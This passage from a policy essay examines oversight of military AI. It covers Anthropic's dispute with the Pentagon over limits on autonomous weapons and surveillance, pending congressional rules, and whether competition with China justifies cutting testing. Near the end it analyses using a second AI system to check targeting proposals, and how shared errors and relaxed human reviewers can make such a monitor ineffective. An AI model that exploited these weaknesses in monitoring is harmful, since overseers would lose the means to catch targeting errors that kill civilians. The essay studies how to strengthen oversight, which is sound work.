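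This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, as Amodei accepted, and he repeatedly offered to help move its work off Claude. But it is a poor reason to forbid contractors from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work. The argument is also stronger against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations than against one that announces its limits before the sale. Amodei says Anthropic's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

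### When the maker thinks its product is not ready

Anthropic's best argument concerns autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. An aircraft maker that knows a wing may break above a certain speed ought to tell the air force, and could reasonably refuse to sell the aircraft for faster flights. AI companies owe their customers the same candour, because their engineers may know of faults that a few weeks of outside testing would miss.

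But testers can measure reliability, and it changes with each model. A limit based on reliability should therefore specify the evidence needed to lift it, such as 3,000 realistic trials without a wrong target. The Pentagon may also know more than the supplier about the complete weapon, including the sensors and other safeguards around the model. The reliability argument supports a clear warning and a limit that lasts until the tests are done, but not a permanent limit.

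This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its larger objection was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and a more reliable model would make that problem worse. That objection concerns what the government should be allowed to do. A company may still refuse such work on grounds of conscience, as Google did when it left Project Maven in 2018, but its engineers have no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

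### Is "lawful" a strong enough limit?

An "all lawful uses" contract is only as strict as the law, which has few specific rules about AI in targeting. Directive 3000.09 is more specific, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. If the update that NSPM-11 ordered is looser, the same contract will allow more uses without anyone renegotiating it.

The Pentagon's lawyers usually make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier cannot challenge their judgement if it cannot see the military's prompts.

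Supporters of the term can fairly reply that general duties, such as the duty to take precautions, rule out more than they seem to. But that duty doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and a court is likely to consider it only after people have died.

As a compromise, the contract could refer to the laws and policies in force on the day both sides sign it. The Pentagon would keep the right to every use that was lawful then, and would have to renegotiate if it later relaxed its rules. This would not help where the original rules were too weak.

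### What Congress has passed and what is pending

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should set the limits by writing the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. He makes this argument in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, in which he and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assess NSPM-11 separately. A statute would bind every supplier and every future defense secretary equally, and elected legislators would pass it after public debate. The main doubt, which Horowitz raises, is that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

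Laws already in force mostly require information. Besides the waiver notices, Congress has asked for annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to have a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027, covering matters such as testing and compliance with ethical principles, but it sets no minimum level of performance. The Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. Maven easily meets the threshold for a major system, 500 users a year, but a specialised targeting model with 50 users might not.

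Congress is now considering stronger rules, mainly in the defence authorisation bill for 2027.

| Proposal | Main provisions on AI | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Human supervision, a way to stop the system, manual fail-safes, and records of target-selection data and logic | Committee finished it on 10 June; talks on a final text under way |
| House defence bill | An updated Pentagon directive that considers many of the same issues, with less detail | Passed by the full House; talks on a final text under way |
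| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | No AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons | Introduced on 2 June; not in the Senate committee's text |

Liang traces most of the Senate text to a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Its requirement to record why a system selected a target would go further than any public rule the Pentagon has now. Whether that requirement applies to Maven will depend on how the final text defines the systems it covers. The bill would also give the independent test office more work, in a year when the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

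If Congress decides, it could easily permit, with conditions, both of the uses that Anthropic refused. The Senate committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, provided that people can supervise and stop them. Its text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

The House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*). Disputes over military spending and Iran make its passage uncertain (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November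 and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), so the AI provisions would probably return if the bill lapsed.

Enforcing these limits could be harder. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A congressional committee that asks an AI company what its model does inside Maven may now have to wait while the administration decides how much the company can reveal.

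## Is faster adoption a reason to reduce oversight?

Many of the safeguards described so far take time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth believes the United States cannot spare that time. The AI strategy he signed in January 2026 for the Department of War tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. Every system falls short of that to some degree, so it matters how large a shortfall is acceptable, but the strategy sets no limit.

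### The case for fewer checks

Hegseth expanded on the strategy days later in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas, which the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He described military AI as a race that the fastest innovator will win. A force that spends six months approving a model may face an enemy whose software is several versions ahead. If the enemy can find a missile launcher in five minutes and the force needs twenty, the enemy will probably fire first, however carefully the force approved its model.

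Slow decisions can also get a force's own troops killed. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq asked for more than 1,000 armoured trucks with V-shaped hulls, which deflect the blast of roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make these trucks a top priority until May 2007, and in the meantime bombs killed many troops in weaker vehicles.

Paperwork is another burden. Hegseth complained of committees that "coordinated but never decided" and abolished three of them. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said AI could help draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 150 full-time staff.

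Finally, commanders already answer for their decisions under the law of armed conflict, and another committee may only make it less clear who is responsible. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. To make responsibility clearer, Hegseth gave each of seven priority AI projects a single leader who reports progress every month.

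The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The idea is sensible, because officials may lose their careers for approving a faulty system but are rarely blamed when delaying a good one leaves soldiers without it. The board gives someone a reason to consider the harm that delay can cause. It cannot waive statutory requirements such as those on AI cybersecurity and assessment teams in the 2026 defence act, which Courtney discusses alongside the strategy in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

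### Would fewer checks win the race?

The argument that competition with China justifies less oversight applies only to checks that come before a system enters service or before a strike. Recording what the commander saw and investigating the strike afterward don't delay it, so competition is no reason to cut either.

Reviews may not be the main obstacle to speed. The strategy gave the board its waiver powers in January, and the seven priority projects had until July 2026 to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed this deadline and has not said how the projects are going. They think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but that the Pentagon now lacks the policies, trained staff and infrastructure to use AI widely. The missed deadline suggests that waiving requirements was not enough, though it doesn't prove that they are right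 about the cause.

Skipping tests gets software into service sooner, but that is an advantage only if the software works. If an enemy discovers that a painted pattern hides launchers from American image recognition, it can paint that pattern on every launcher it has. Mistakes can also start a confrontation with the rival a country is racing. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe, mistakenly, that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

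The race argument is strongest for defences against missiles and drones, where an enemy's improvement can make last year's software useless. It is weaker for fixed sites.

### When does waiting cost more than it saves?

Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a week and its current software gets four of them wrong. A new version will probably get only two wrong, but it may have a hidden fault that would raise the number to 12.

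| Chance of the hidden fault | Average mistakes per week if the force uses the new version untested | Effect of each week of testing |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 3 | One extra mistake |
| 20% | 4 | No difference |
| 30% | 5 | One mistake prevented |

Hegseth would be right in the first case and wrong in the last, but the force usually has to test the software to find out which case applies. If it skips the test, a fault will keep causing mistakes until somebody notices.

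No public figures show how often new targeting software has such a fault. The nearest evidence is about a decade old and concerns weapons in general. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 75 operational tests in the 2015 fiscal year. Of these, 48 revealed problems serious enough to count against the system, and in 29 (39 percent of all the tests) at least some of the serious problems were new. DOT&E was judging the value of its own work, and a fault in equipment such as a ship's crane is weak evidence about language models. Still, these tests came late in development, after engineers had had years to find the faults themselves.

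GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) provides some evidence about whether oversight causes delay. It covered 454 programmes that the test office had overseen. Officials from the armed services, who had reason to complain, named 42 with significant disputes over testing, or about 9 percent. GAO examined ten of these disputes and found that the test office had valid concerns in all of them. Only three, over a destroyer, the F-35 fighter and an aircraft carrier, had considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. The destroyer and F-35 disputes involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs.

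POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* argues that GAO debunked the claim that testing causes gridlock. That goes too far, because GAO counted disputes and did not measure how long undisputed tests take. A month's delay also matters more for an AI model that will be out of date in a year than for an aircraft carrier that will serve for 50. But GAO's findings undermine the idea that independent testers routinely hold up weapons for no good reason.

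Testing did not cause the delay in getting armoured trucks to Iraq. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that Marine Corps officials had failed to act properly on a 2005 request for the trucks. Once the trucks became a priority, the Pentagon tested them in stages while factories were already building them. The episode supports making decisions faster and testing alongside production, but not cutting tests.

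Hegseth based his cuts to the test office on an internal review, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that there was no evidence the Pentagon had assessed the operational effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). They warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. The cuts are expected to save $300 million a year, which is 0.4 percent of that sum, so the office would not have to prevent much waste to pay for itself. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will cost far more than the cuts save. This is plausible but hard to verify, because fewer people will be testing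 weapons for faults.

### How to tell paperwork from a useful check

A check that only takes up time usually repeats an earlier one with the same documents, or produces a report that nobody acts on. Security approvals are a likely example, because software that one part of the Pentagon has approved may need another approval elsewhere, even if the code is identical. In October 2026 Michael ordered a study that will consider shared or reciprocal approvals for classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. This is a promising way to save time, since reviewers could check only any settings that differ on the second network.

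It is better to judge a check by the decisions it changed, and how much those decisions mattered, than by the number of errors it found. An error count can overstate or understate a check's value. A reviewer who returns 500 files for missing signatures has 500 findings but may not have prevented a single mistaken strike. A test can also be valuable without finding anything new. DOT&E describes faults in a system that defends Navy ships against missiles. The contractor's tests had already revealed the faults, but fixing them was a low priority until a realistic test showed that ships could fail to stop incoming cruise missiles.

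A check that has never found an error is harder to judge, though planting known errors would show whether it can catch them. Suppliers may work more carefully because they expect the check, in which case errors will increase after officials remove it. Officials should therefore keep measuring the error rate for some time after they cut a check.

At SpaceX, Hegseth praised Elon Musk's method: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and accelerate like hell." According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk also says that people who don't restore at least 10 percent of what they deleted haven't deleted enough. That works in a rocket factory because a missing part soon causes a visible failure, often the explosion of an uncrewed rocket. A headquarters that stops comparing old target records with new images may get no such signal when it strikes the wrong building, so before it removes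 that check, it needs another way to detect the mistake.

### Do commanders and the law provide enough accountability?

Giving each project one leader is an improvement, but it matters what the leader has to account for. The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, as well as measures of use and "mission impact", but it does not require a count of wrong targets. Hegseth also warned that officials who block progress "can work somewhere else". A tester who finds a serious fault two days before a deadline may wonder whether reporting it counts as blocking. Including the error rate with the deployment time in each monthly report would help, because the leader would have to explain both.

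Accountability under the law of armed conflict mostly comes after a strike, and it depends on someone establishing the facts. Stars and Stripes reported that in May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry into the Minab school strike was nearly finished and committed to publishing an unclassified version. By October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the elections.

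Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 dropped its predecessor's layered pre-deployment reviews but kept its language on human accountability. With fewer reviews beforehand, investigations afterwards have to catch more of the errors, so it makes little sense to cut both.

### Do troops use what they trust?

Some supporters of oversight argue that it speeds up adoption, because soldiers avoid software they don't trust. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI relied on this idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that predictable and transparent systems should win operators' confidence. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped its faults.

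A fault that testers find in private may harm adoption less than one that users discover in combat, though the evidence from military users is thin. The best example may be the Patriot air-defence system, which the Air Force effectively took out of the 2003 Iraq war after it had shot down two friendly aircraft. In laboratory experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

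Soldiers and officials took up AI very quickly while the Pentagon was trying to shorten its reviews. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* quotes Michael's figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million, about 43 percent of the workforce, in June 2026. Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September. This growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that people wait for assurance before they use a tool.

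User counts don't show that people trust the software with a strike. They include anyone who drafts emails with a chatbot, and some units may use AI because the strategy threatens the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of it.

An exercise could test the claim by giving every unit the software but only half of them a one-page summary of where it tends to fail. Researchers would then compare how often each group accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. If the informed group used the software less but made fewer mistakes, assurance would have slowed adoption and still been worth having. Supporters of oversight would therefore do better to argue that it prevents errors than that it speeds adoption.

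### What civilian harm costs a military force

The Joint Staff and the combatant commands have made a more practical argument. According to the DoD OIG evaluation of the civilian-harm programme, they warned that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and diverts staff to dealing with the consequences. Their officials also said that cutting the programme would leave forces with a poorer picture of the battlefield and raise the risk of failed strikes, local resistance, enemy propaganda, damaged alliances and longer wars.

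Targeting errors waste munitions. If 2 percent of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign had been wrong (a hypothetical rate), American forces would have used weapons on 260 places with no military value, and the launchers or radars those weapons should have hit would still be working.

The broader warnings are professional judgements, which the inspectors recorded but did not measure. Research on insurgencies supports one of them. Condra and Shapiro found in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) that insurgent attacks in Iraq tended to increase after coalition forces killed civilians. An air campaign against a state may work differently, because the people it angers have fewer ways to attack the force responsible.

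Keeping allies is another reason for restraint. War on the Rocks argues that democracies will never beat authoritarian states at using force without limits. Their advantage, in its view, is legitimacy, which holds alliances together and keeps voters willing to support a war. British targeting doctrine allows for such concerns by having a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it would be wise. In the port town, a lawful strike on the launcher might still persuade a neighbouring country to close its airspace to the attacker, a risk that more accurate image recognition would not reveal.

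Legitimacy is difficult to measure, and allies also care about winning. It is therefore a weak argument for oversight in general, but a good one for checks whose results outsiders can see. An allied minister who has to explain a mistaken strike to parliament will want to know what the attackers checked and who investigated, while knowing how many committees approved the software is unlikely to help.

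### Could AI do some of the checking?

War on the Rocks takes a middle position. It accepts that existing reviews cannot keep up with 1,000 strikes a day, but proposes that governments redesign them rather than abandon them. AI would challenge each target proposal, and people would focus on the most important judgements. Governments would agree on those judgements before the systems are fully in use.

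The Pentagon already divides the work this way when AI helps to write software. Its September 2026 rules treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk. All such code must pass much the same review and security testing as code written by people, but the rules require human approval for changes to security- or safety-critical functions.

For targeting, a second AI system could receive only the coordinates and alleged type of target, without the first system's brief. It would look for evidence that the target is wrong and give the source and date of anything it found. Staff would examine every objection and a random sample of targets with no objections. A strike on an isolated radar with no objections could be approved quickly. Any strike near civilians, or with serious political consequences, would go to people with the time and authority to refuse it.

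Using a second system to check the first could work very well or achieve almost nothing, depending on whether the two systems make the same mistakes and whether people trust the second one too much. Suppose the first system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The second system catches 80 percent of the errors it would not make itself and none of the errors it would. Reviewers reject every error the second system flags and normally catch 40 percent of the rest.

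| Arrangement | Errors left after the second AI | Share of those that people catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People only | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| Second AI shares no errors, people stay careful | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Second AI shares half the errors, people stay careful | 60 | 40% | 36 |
| Second AI shares half the errors, people relax | 60 | 10% | 54 |
| Second AI shares half the errors, people stop checking | 60 | 0% | 60 |

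In the last case, the force has bought a second AI system, removed its reviewers and ended up with as many mistakes as before. Research on forecasting models suggests that shared errors could be a serious problem even between models from different companies. If both systems read the same outdated database, they could easily share more than half of their errors.

A force could find out which row describes its own headquarters by planting errors of both sorts in an exercise. Some would be visible in a new image, and others, such as a school still listed as a barracks, would be in records that both systems use. The force would also have to count the time staff spend on false objections, because questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, as War on the Rocks concedes. War on the Rocks also suggests that limits could loosen as AI improves. A low number of uncaught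 errors in such exercises would be a better reason to loosen them than the release of a new model.

People trained to challenge target proposals could help design these exercises, or replace the second system if it falls short. The Army revived a red-team school for this sort of work, and its first course ran in autumn 2023. The inspector general reports that the Army has since stopped funding the instructors.

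### Deciding whether to remove a check

Anyone who proposes removing a check should have to write down which error it catches and how often, how much delay it causes, and what would replace it. They should also set a date for comparing error rates before and after the removal, and name an official who can restore the check. The table applies this test to six possible removals. Its decisions are suggestions that better data could overturn.

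| Proposed cut | Error the check catches | How often | Delay | What would replace it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second security approval of identical software | Unsafe settings on the new network | Compare its findings with the first review's | Weeks or months | A shared approval and a check of the differences | Cut |
| Council that discusses every AI project | Projects that conflict or overlap | Count the projects it changed last year | Up to a month per meeting | One named leader for each project | Cut if it changed little |
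| Operational test of a new targeting model | Faults that appear with ordinary users in realistic conditions | Unknown for AI; 29 of 75 weapons tests in 2015 found new serious problems | Weeks or months | Trials on live data without strikes, plus short exercises | Shorten, but keep |
| Comparison of a fixed target with a recent image | Buildings whose use has changed | Unknown; check a random sample | Perhaps half an hour | AI comparison, with people checking objections and a sample | Keep until the AI catches as many planted errors |
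| Human approval of each shot at an incoming missile | Friendly aircraft that look like missiles | Measure in simulated attacks | Seconds that the crew may not have | Safe corridors for aircraft and narrower firing criteria | Replace during heavy missile attacks |
| Log of what the commander saw | Causes of a mistaken strike, so that they do not recur | Count the investigations that relied on it | None before the strike | Nothing equivalent | Keep |
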